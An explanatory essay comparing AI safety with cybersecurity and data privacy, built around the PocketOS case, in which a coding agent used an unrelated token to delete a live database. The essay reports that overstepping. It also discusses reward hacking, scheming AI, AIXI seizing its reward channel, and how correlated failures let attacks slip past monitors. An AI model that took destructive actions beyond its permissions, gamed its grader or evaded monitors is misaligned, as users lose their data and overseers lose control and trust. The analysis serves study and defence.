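# AI Safety Compared with Cybersecurity and Data Privacy: The Arguments, Their Effects and Their Limits

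## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm that no attacker intended. People who explain it to newcomers, company boards or legislators often compare it to cybersecurity or data privacy. Cybersecurity protects computer systems and data against attackers. Data privacy, also called data protection, is the law and practice governing how organisations collect, use, keep and disclose information about identifiable people. Both are older fields with established professions, statutes and budgets, and the comparison usually comes with a recommendation that AI safety adopt the older field's habits, tools or regulators. Whether that recommendation follows depends on whether AI safety resembles the older field in the ways relevant to it.

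### A deletion without an attacker

PocketOS is a small American company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of the text it produces runs as commands. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

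Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the service when it hit a credential mismatch, roughly a login that didn't work. Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, quotes at length a post in which the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next. The agent searched for an access token (a string of characters that proves to the hosting company that a request comes from its customer), found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and the backups. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, rental firms had customers at the counter the next morning and no record of who they were. Railway, the hosting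 company, later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane.

Nobody had attacked the system or told the agent to delete a database. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's interface honoured it as it would have honoured a request from any script. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. The caution is fair, because a model's explanation of its actions is more generated text, not a log of what happened inside it. However, the command and the token also appear in Railway's account.

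The security team has a good claim to this problem. Crane had made the token to manage web domains, but it could delete anything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Abdelwahab wrote that it did, but that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted immediately. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends the familiar measures of treating agents as privileged identities, putting hard limits on what they can do, and keeping backups somewhere else.

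The privacy officer has a claim too, because privacy law covers the loss of personal data as well as leaks. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or disclosure of personal data. *Personal data breaches*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a similar case in which a university employee accidentally deletes a file of alumni contact details and colleagues re-create it from a backup. That is a breach, though not one serious enough for the university to have to tell the alumni. PocketOS served American firms, so European and British law probably didn't apply to it. Under either law, however, a privacy officer would have had to deal with the loss of renters' names and bookings.

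Neither office would ordinarily ask why a model faced with a login problem produced a command to delete a volume. Crane also put that question off. He blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post. The question will probably come up again. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved, although Cyera sells data security products and has an interest in a high number.

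Part of the difficulty is that the deletion was not an ordinary bug. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so if a script deletes a database, somebody can find the line responsible and remove it. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numerical parameters that a training process adjusted until the model's outputs scored well on a very large set of examples. No engineer chose the individual numbers, and none of them is an instruction such as "delete the volume if the login fails". Developers can steer the finished model by adding instructions in plain English to the text it receives, but these only make some outputs more likely and others less likely. They can't block any. PocketOS's agent was running under a rule, beginning with "NEVER" in capitals, against destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for, although the rule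 as the agent quoted it named commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. A 48-hour delay in Railway's own code, by contrast, is conventional software and applies to every caller.

### How an argument from analogy runs

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a case where the same system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves look alike. An argument from analogy adds an inference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives it this form: a familiar source S resembles a less familiar target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The premises give the conclusion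 some support but don't guarantee it.

Railway's interface had an argument of this kind built into it, whether or not anyone at the company ever spelled it out. Its designers had in mind engineers typing commands and scripts that deploy software automatically. With callers like these, a valid request to delete something meant that somebody wanted it gone. Then agents began to use the same interface with the same tokens, and the inference carried over to them. Laid out in two columns, as the philosopher of science Mary Hesse liked to do it, and with labels that mostly go back to John Maynard Keynes, it looks like this:

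| | Deployment script (source) | Coding agent (target) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** (accepted likenesses) | Presents a valid token; calls the same interface; runs with no person approving each step | The same |
| **Negative analogy** (accepted differences) | A person wrote the commands beforehand | The model composes the commands during the task |
| **Neutral analogy** (nobody knows yet) | Many harmless runs are a good guide to the next run | Open |
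| **Hypothetical analogy** (the feature that the argument carries over) | A valid delete request means that somebody wanted the deletion | Inferred, and false at PocketOS |

The argument fails even though the likenesses outnumber the differences. A script's delete request is evidence of what somebody wanted only because somebody wrote it, so a request that nobody wrote doesn't provide that evidence.

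Counting similarities is generally a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that nobody has found an acceptable formal rule to replace it. Hesse proposed a condition on content instead. She held that the argument is unacceptable once the source's essential properties turn out to be among the known differences. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Conservation is central to how fluids flow, so in her view the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. The word "essential" makes this condition hard to apply. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways that seem essential, yet the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with the same surface area.

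Paul Bartha, who develops that objection, makes the test depend on the particular conclusion. The first step is to explain why the known similarities go together with Q in the source. The second is to check whether the target lacks anything that explanation relies on. If it does, the difference is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. Other differences do not defeat it.

Bartha's test rules out some analogies but protects others from objections. The same comparison between the script and the agent can support a different conclusion, that a token without permission to delete volumes limits the damage. In the source case, this holds because the interface refuses the request, whoever or whatever sends it. The fact that a model composes its own commands is a real difference, but it doesn't affect this conclusion because the explanation doesn't depend on who wrote the command. To challenge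 the conclusion, an objector has to say which difference between AI and ordinary software breaks which link in the explanation, not just that the two differ.

Arguments from analogy also differ in how much they are meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that merely show an idea to be worth investigating. "AI safety is like cybersecurity" can be meant either way, and a listener who hears the strong version when the speaker meant the weak one will think the analogy proves far more than the speaker intended. Analogies also direct research. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the light that elements give off for harmonic patterns. The analogy broke down, and quantum theory eventually explained the spectral lines in an entirely different way. The encyclopedia considers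 it worse when an analogy becomes entrenched, because the people who work under it go on producing data that fit it.

### Drawing the line between safety and security

Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that only people with permission can change it, and availability means that the people who need it can access it. CERN's *Data Breach* applies the same three terms to personal data and includes accidents under each, so the PocketOS deletion counts as an availability breach.

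Data protection shares this vocabulary but has a different purpose. The European regulation sets out to protect the rights and freedoms of natural persons, and it applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a renter's booking but generally not a company's source code. An organisation can therefore guard its customers' records flawlessly and still break data protection law by using them for something it had no right to do.

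AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their weights against deliberate attack. Its boundary with AI safety is disputed. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose to distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. A security problem then involves a valuable asset, an adversary who means to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use.

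In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from *m*. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. A very simple checksum is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. If Alice sends 4072, the checksum is 3, because 4 + 0 + 7 + 2 = 13. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob receives 4012, calculates 7 instead of 3, and knows that something went wrong.

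Now suppose that Eve intercepts the message and wants Bob to read 9072. She changes the first digit, works out the new checksum (the digits add up to 18, so it is 8) and sends both. Bob's sum agrees with hers. The cyclic redundancy check that Lin and colleagues use in their version catches noise far better than adding digits does, but Eve can redo it just as easily because the calculation is also public. Bob needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Alice calculates from the message *m* and a secret key *k* that only she and Bob have. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce the matching code without the key.

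Noise and an attacker also differ in how often they get past a check. A message completely scrambled by noise passes the digit sum about one time in ten and a 32-bit redundancy check about one time in four billion, while Eve passes either check every time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to trigger at will a failure that happens by accident once in a million runs. Safety engineers can therefore use past accident rates, while security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case.

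Lin and colleagues don't dwell on two further features of the example. The authentication code detects noise as well as Eve's tampering, so the security tool also does the safety job, but the checksum can't do the security job. Neither tool catches Alice's own mistakes. If she types 4702 when she means 4072, the checksum and the code both match, and Bob gets an authentic but wrong message.

The PocketOS case looks a lot like that, since the token was valid and the request was genuine. By the intent-based definitions, the deletion was a safety failure because there was an asset and a vulnerability, the overpowered token, but no adversary. Yet the repairs were ordinary security and operations measures: a delay on deletions, including deletions of backups, and a promise of clearer token permissions. So the definitions sort failures by cause reasonably well, at least when the model isn't itself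 pursuing aims its developers never intended, but they are less useful for predicting which field's tools will help.

Others draw the line between safety and security differently. For Qi and colleagues, safety typically means keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They also list many competing definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about safety mainly as a problem of accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) included many security problems in safety, while at least one writer from the security field treats safety as part of security. A US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, but the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts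 malicious use as a safety matter. Britain's AI Safety Institute has since become the AI Security Institute.

Qi and colleagues describe how this ambiguity could leave protection against attackers out of AI rules without anyone having argued against it. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and include attacks without saying so, while policymakers who are used to keeping safety and security apart read the narrower meaning.

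### Mindset, method and institution

Someone who says that AI safety is like cybersecurity may have any of three claims in mind, and people slide between them easily.

One argument is that people working on AI safety should adopt the mindset of security researchers, who ask how a system could be made to fail and distrust any design that rests on an unexamined assumption. Qi and colleagues give an example from the debate over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own restrictions. Critics said jailbreaks didn't matter because the bomb-making advice people extracted with them was naive and useless. A security researcher would already count a reliable way around the restriction as a failure, however useful the current advice is, because the system is supposed to enforce that restriction. At PocketOS, the same habit would have meant asking what else the domain token could do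 before leaving it in a file.

A more specific claim, about method, is that particular techniques, such as narrow permissions, worst-case analysis or the software patch, also work on AI systems. Each technique needs its own argument, because each works for its own reason. Cybersecurity may not always be the right field to borrow from. According to Qi and colleagues, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, points AI safety towards practice in transport and healthcare, and recommends the agency's cybersecurity framework for AI security.

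The claim about institutions is that security agencies, corporate security departments or privacy regulators should take charge of AI safety. Whether they should depends on their mandates, staff and legal powers, and very little on how technically similar the fields are. For example, preventing accidents at a nuclear reactor and keeping saboteurs out of it concern the same building, but Qi and colleagues note that governments handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately in negotiations and treaties, with separate legal frameworks and channels for sharing information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

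Any of the three can hold without the others. A researcher might fully adopt the security mindset and use it to conclude that patching does not carry over to learned systems. Narrow permissions might work well for AI agents in a firm where software engineers, not the security department, manage the agents. In some countries, a privacy regulator might be the sensible body to oversee AI because it already has inspectors and the power to fine, even if few of the concepts in its statute fit.

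The comparison with data protection can be divided into the same parts. A supporter might want to borrow its impact assessment, a documented analysis of a planned system's risks that an organisation makes before using it, but not the regulator who reads it. The regulator's powers are in turn limited to its subject matter. In Britain an organisation has 72 hours to report a notifiable breach of personal data to the ICO, and failure to report can bring a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2 per cent of global turnover. If an agent at a British firm had made the same error but erased source code containing no personal data, there would have been no personal data breach to report.

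## The argument for treating AI safety as cybersecurity

Writers who compare AI safety to cybersecurity rarely set out the whole argument. They usually give one or two reasons and leave the reader to supply the rest. In full, it runs like this:

1. Something searches for gaps in an AI system's safeguards.
2. People can find the flaws, fix them and distribute the fix.
3. People can confine a component from outside even if they can't trust it.
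4. Failures are usually small enough to learn from.
5. Therefore the methods and people of cybersecurity carry over to AI safety.

The first four hold for most ordinary software, and they explain why security work is effective there. Companies pay people to attack their websites because criminals will attack them anyway. They write patches because one patch repairs every copy, and they run programs they don't trust under restricted accounts. They also tend to survive their mistakes. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, cites the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, paid millions of dollars in fines, and soon saw its share price recover.

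*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) comes close to listing the same premises when it draws lessons from cybersecurity for AI. It recommends overlapping defences, continual updates, watching for unusual behaviour, trusting no component automatically, and planning for containment and recovery on the assumption that attackers will eventually get in.

Under Bartha's test, a borrowed method needs only the premises that explain why it works. Restricting a model's permissions, for example, doesn't depend on being able to patch it. This matters because some of the comparison's best-known advocates reject one or more of the premises, and they disagree about which ones to reject.

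### The security mindset

LessWrong's page on the security mindset quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to its owner. Buyers are meant to paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. The product proves ownership only if people paint their own valuables and nobody else's, and a person with the security mindset notices that assumption at once.

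Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this habit of thought to AI. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral starts with the contrast between accident and attack that Alice and Bob's checksum illustrated. She imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. If the program received a billion random inputs a second, nothing would go wrong before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might still work out a bad input and send it.

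Coral adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the optimisation, meaning the systematic search for a particular outcome. This extends the premise about searching from hackers to AI, because a system looking for the best way to reach a goal also searches. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky published much of his thinking about AI, gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, which is a number it receives through an input channel. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. The example has no attacker, and the design works exactly as specified. However, AIXI is a mathematical construction that no computer can run, so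 it illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence about language models.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", his term for imagining attacks and blocking each one. Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, encrypts it, and then hides the key too. In his dialogue, Amber accepts that two hidden keys might be better than one but finds seven silly. Coral explains that an attacker who has found two keys has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, and will get the other five in the same way.

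Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets no passwords from it directly, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Coral would still protect the file in case somebody breaks the hash.

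Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. He describes a conversation with someone who thought an AI system was unlikely to improve itself rapidly overnight while its programmers slept. Yudkowsky answered that safety shouldn't depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approves the change. It would then be safe at any speed of improvement, provided the measurement and suspension worked.

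Arbital also notes a limit to the comparison. If all goes well, the AI is not an adversary, so the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm, with containment second. The article illustrates why with a program that guards a 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it only answers "Yep" or "Nope". But it checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to get its "Nope". An attacker who times the answers can find the letters one by one. If the password is all lower-case letters, this takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays, while blind guessing could take 26²⁰, about 2 × 10²⁸. Attackers demonstrated a more complicated version of this attack against real web servers in 2003.

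The builder had proved what the program would answer but overlooked the timing of its answers. Arbital warns that people might overlook many more such channels if they tried to confine something far more intelligent than themselves, and it calls security against a superintelligence unobtainable. The article strongly recommends the security mindset, but it rejects the premise about confinement for the most capable systems. It also rejects relying on learning from failure with those systems. If the fate of the world depends on an operating system staying unhackable for a century, the article advises avoiding that dependence.

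A commenter on the article objected that it conflated two problems. Developers who optimise a system for some target may get what they asked for and dislike the result, or they may get a system that pursues something else. The commenter accepted that caution makes sense for the first problem, but thought the article had merely asserted that the second resembles security. A reply defended the comparison by arguing that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong aim may pretend to have the right one, so checking it would be like checking a cipher that skilled people want to break. On that reasoning, the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence that a given model is able and inclined to pretend.

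The commenter also argued that some safety proposals would make AI a hundred times as expensive, and that nobody would adopt them however well they handled exotic failures. The commenter preferred to find workable approaches first and then attack them with the full security mindset, and guessed that this order would have worked well for the early cryptographers too.

### Attack and repair

*Security Mindset* turns the habit into a routine. Software teams describe each planned feature in a "user story", and the routine calls for three "abuser stories" to go with each one. For example, someone might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, or pay minus $100 and ask for a refund.

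Repairing flaws went less well. Every year the practitioner tested one organisation's website and reported the same flaw, which let an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The organisation responded each time by adding a filter for the latest attack text, but such filters only stop attacks that somebody has already seen. A proper fix would have changed how the site wrote user input into its pages, so that browsers always treated it as text, not code. The practitioner still recommends collecting known attacks, because the industry needed a great many examples before it understood the proper fix. AI developers may not get that many. The practitioner thinks the first real failure of a very powerful system has a high chance of killing everyone.

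*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same cycle has started with language models. Developers add safety by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of requests that the model should refuse. Attackers find wording that gets around this training, developers train against that wording, and attackers find new wording. New attacks take much less effort to develop than new defences, so defenders who only react will keep losing. The paper draws six analogies with older security problems and concludes that developers should design for safety from the beginning, with mathematical guarantees where a failure could be catastrophic.

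This makes the premise about fixing flaws ambiguous, because a fix can remove either one attack or the whole class to which it belongs. Only removing the class ends the cycle, and security engineers have sometimes managed this. The practitioner found ways to make about 80 per cent of the types of web application vulnerability impossible for developers to introduce, often by taking a dangerous capability away from them altogether, but doubts that AI researchers would accept such restrictions. Guarantees are also limited because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, they depend on the chosen safety specification and model of the world. A proof about the wrong specification would not make the system any safer.

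The conclusion of the five-premise argument mentions people as well as methods, and the practitioner and Yudkowsky largely agree about the people. The practitioner found that support from an organisation's leaders, above all in what they rewarded, predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, goes further. Amber wants to send a security adviser to a start-up building drones to buy and sell goods. Coral replies that one adviser can't add security to a finished design, and that someone with the security mindset needs roughly the authority of a co-founder. She also expects a secure version to take at least 50 per cent longer to develop, or two years longer if that is less. Coral is a fictional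 expert and the practitioner's finding comes from one career, so neither her figures nor his finding establishes how much difference such people would make at an AI company.

### Layers and alarms

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes a more hopeful lesson from the same field. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he wrote that he expects AI safety, like computer security, to come from defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, and from infrastructure that developers have to build in advance, rather than from "one magic insight". Finding a software vulnerability helps nobody unless vendors can already distribute digitally signed patches. Even known remedies spread slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. In *The state of AI safety in four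 fake graphs* (2026), Barak again denied that one clever idea would solve alignment, and he listed resistance to attackers among the unsolved problems.

An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes a similar strategy and compares it to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would build many largely independent ways to detect misalignment, such as examining a model's internal workings, deliberately provoking bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release. They would then correct the problems they found. The strategy assumes that misalignment shows early signs and leaves time to respond, which is the premise about survivable failures.

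Yudkowsky advises starting with one line of defence that should simply work. His character Coral describes an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, hoping that at least one will hold, and predicts that an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. Coral accepts extra layers behind a solid one. Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Barak comes from the different opponents they have in mind. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can outwit all its guards combined, whereas Barak expects well-behaved AI systems to outnumber and overpower the others.

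Barak also ranks detection above prevention. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Much work on AI safety aims to make models refuse harmful requests, but a determined person who is refused will look for help elsewhere. Models also often can't identify the people they should refuse. If 90 per cent of the people who ask a certain question about biology have good reasons, refusing to answer denies them help, but answering also helps the 10 per cent who don't. A monitor can flag the question for investigation without blocking it.

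Barak describes the difference as two games. An attacker needs only one success in the refusal game but has to escape notice every time in the detection game. He gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that a refusal fails once in 1,000 tries and a weak monitor catches only 1 per cent of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets an answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that the monitor misses all of them is 0.99ⁿ.

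| | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets at least one answer | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| The monitor misses every try | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

The refusals are far more reliable than the monitor on any single try, but after 1,000 tries the monitor is more reliable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the general point that under repeated exposure, developers can't assume they have solved the problem by making each failure rare.

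The 0.004 per cent figure overstates the monitor's effectiveness, however, because an attacker stops after getting an answer and may not need 1,000 tries. If the company instead cuts the attacker off at the first alarm, each try has a 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 chance of producing an undetected answer, and a 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.01099 chance of producing an answer, an alarm or both. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 9 per cent chance that the attacker gets an answer before any alarm. That is much lower than 63 per cent, but if the attacker can start again under new accounts, ten accounts raise the chance to about 61 per cent. This is a good reason for the identity checks, like those banks make on their customers, that Barak wants alongside monitoring.

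All of these figures assume that tries are independent, but real tries may be far from independent. If every try by a given attacker had the same result, 1,000 tries would get an answer with probability 0.1 per cent, the same as one try, and would escape the monitor with probability 99 per cent. Correlation between tries therefore helps the defender in the refusal game but hurts the defender in the detection game, where an attacker who finds wording that the monitor doesn't recognise can keep using it. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than independent tries would suggest.

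The calculation also depends on someone acting on the alarm. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security monitoring as a chain that ends with a human reviewer of limited capacity. If a service received 10 million harmless requests a day and its monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, reviewers would face 100,000 false alarms daily. Barak treats this as a matter of how much the company will spend on investigation. He also concedes that monitoring conflicts with privacy, because a person or a program has to read users' requests. A company also cannot monitor a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

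In the LessWrong discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one reader agreed that detection matters more but found the example of harmful user requests odd, because these seemed a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. The reader wanted to use detection to catch a scheming AI, one that deceives its developers while pursuing its own aims, because a clear case might change what companies and governments do. Barak replied that he prefers existing examples but thinks the point holds more broadly, because some detection will always be necessary if even a small fraction of AI systems are misaligned.

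Detecting attacks by a model seems different from detecting attacks by people because copies of a model share the same weights. Catching one copy is therefore evidence against all of them, whereas catching one human attacker reveals little about the next. The copies' attempts are also unlikely to be independent, so if one copy can evade the monitor, the others probably can too.

### When layers fail together

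Defence in depth similarly depends on its layers failing independently. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they miss independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If their misses are perfectly correlated, all three miss the same attacks, so 10 per cent get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

In a simple model of the cases in between, the three layers succeed or fail together with probability *r*, and independently otherwise. An attack then gets through with probability 0.1*r* + 0.001(1 − *r*), and *r* is also the correlation between the misses of any two layers. Even at *r* = 0.2, about 2.1 per cent of attacks get through, 21 times the figure for independent layers.

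The correlation will probably be high when the layers are similar language models, for example one that answers requests, another that screens them and a third that reviews the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models that shared a developer or base architecture, or that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make the mistakes more diverse. This is awkward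 for developers, who have most reason to rely on AI monitors when a model's errors become too subtle for people to spot.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. With *r* = 0.77 in the simple model, 7.7 per cent of attacks would get past all three layers, so the second and third layers together would stop fewer than a quarter of the attacks the first missed. This is only a rough guide, because forecasting errors are not the same as missed attacks.

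*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested a larger group. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. A safety system can instead block a request whenever any one layer objects, though this causes more false alarms. Under that rule, the important figure is the share of questions that all 15 models got wrong, which was 1.6 per cent. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, that share would have been only 0.003 per cent. Faulty questions could account for some of the difference.

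These experiments measured wrong answers to ordinary questions and did not test safety monitors under attack. An attack would probably make the problem worse, because an attacker looks for inputs that defeat every model at once, and the test questions were not chosen to do that. This is Coral's point about the seven keys, that whatever defeats the first layer is likely to defeat the next if both were built the same way. Extra layers can even make a system less secure. The designers of Germany's Enigma cipher machine added a component that sent each letter back through the wheels. As Arbital recounts, this meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

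The remedy is to combine layers that work in different ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether training-based safety methods fail in the same ways, considers monitoring and safety evaluations promising additions because they differ so much from training. Permission controls differ even more because they don't depend on the model's internal state. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes this point in arguing that developers should "build security on distrust". Permission checks can fail too, as a token with excessive permissions showed at PocketOS. But that failure came from a configuration mistake, and there is no particular reason to expect such mistakes to coincide with the inputs that fool a language model.

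## Does AI safety have an adversary?

The argument for treating AI safety as cybersecurity assumes that something searches for gaps in an AI system's safeguards. Security engineers call it an adversary if it also adapts when they defend a weak point, as a burglar would but rain leaking through a roof would not. For an AI system, the adversary might be a person attacking it, the trained model itself, or the training process that produced the model. Security engineers would take different precautions against each.

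### A person, a model or a training process

AI safety clearly has human adversaries. They try to steal models' weights or trick models into giving dangerous advice, and when one trick stops working they try another. Security practice begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Defenders then limit access, watch for misuse and shut out the people responsible. AI mainly changes what attackers can do. In an August 2026 report on an intrusion by its own AI agents, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the limits of human attention will slow it down.

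A trained model counts as an adversary only if its behaviour includes looking for weak points and working round defences. The closest equivalent in ordinary security is an untrustworthy employee, who already has a badge and a password. Employers give staff no more access than their jobs need, require a colleague's approval for dangerous actions, and keep records that staff can't edit. An organisation can take the same precautions with a model without first knowing whether it is trustworthy, but they slow down a trustworthy model as much as an untrustworthy one.

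The training process is the strangest candidate for an adversary. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If some attempts score well in a way the developers didn't intend, the algorithm makes that behavior more likely too, even though nothing in the process aims to break the grader. Researchers call this reward hacking.

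Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in one out of 10,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of the shortcut because the shortcut scores better than honest work. After 10 rounds the model takes the shortcut in about 9 per cent of attempts, and after 20 rounds in about 99 per cent. The noise on Alice and Bob's line, by contrast, is as likely to get past their checksum on the millionth message as on the first.

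If developers close a gap in the grader, the algorithm continues to reinforce whatever scores best, which may be honest work or may exploit another gap. Training is therefore a kind of search, but it doesn't involve planning how to get around a particular defence. A security engineer would still want somebody to attack the grader before training starts. They would also want people to read the high-scoring attempts, because software teams usually investigate failures and a reward hack looks like a success.

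### Pope's objection and the replies

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison with security misleads people about training. He argued this in a critique of a podcast interview with Yudkowsky and defended it in the comments. He understood the security mindset to assume that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. He saw no reason to accept that assumption, and argued that someone training a model to have good values usually has no clever opponent looking for flaws in the method. He added that the security mindset seemed a terrible approach to raising children with good values.

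Pope wrote in the comments that the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". He argued that mathematical principles determine how readily a training process produces a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions, and that these principles don't change in response to researchers studying them. He thought the field had already made enormous progress, and gave the example of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on small sets of examples. The model tended to learn superficial shortcuts from the examples when it had little earlier training on general text, but tended to learn the linguistic rule when it had much more.

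Pope accepted that a misaligned AI, once created, would be an intelligent adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. The remaining dispute is whether security intuitions help developers before such a model exists.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that training isn't an attempt to trick anybody, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the given examples. A neutral search like this could still find a program that works against its developers. Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, and the defender expected few of the possible choices to produce a well-behaved AI. On this view, developers need the security mindset while making those choices, because the resulting AI may be an opponent. In response to Pope's point about children, the defender, who lived with three small children, pointed to the need for childproofing.

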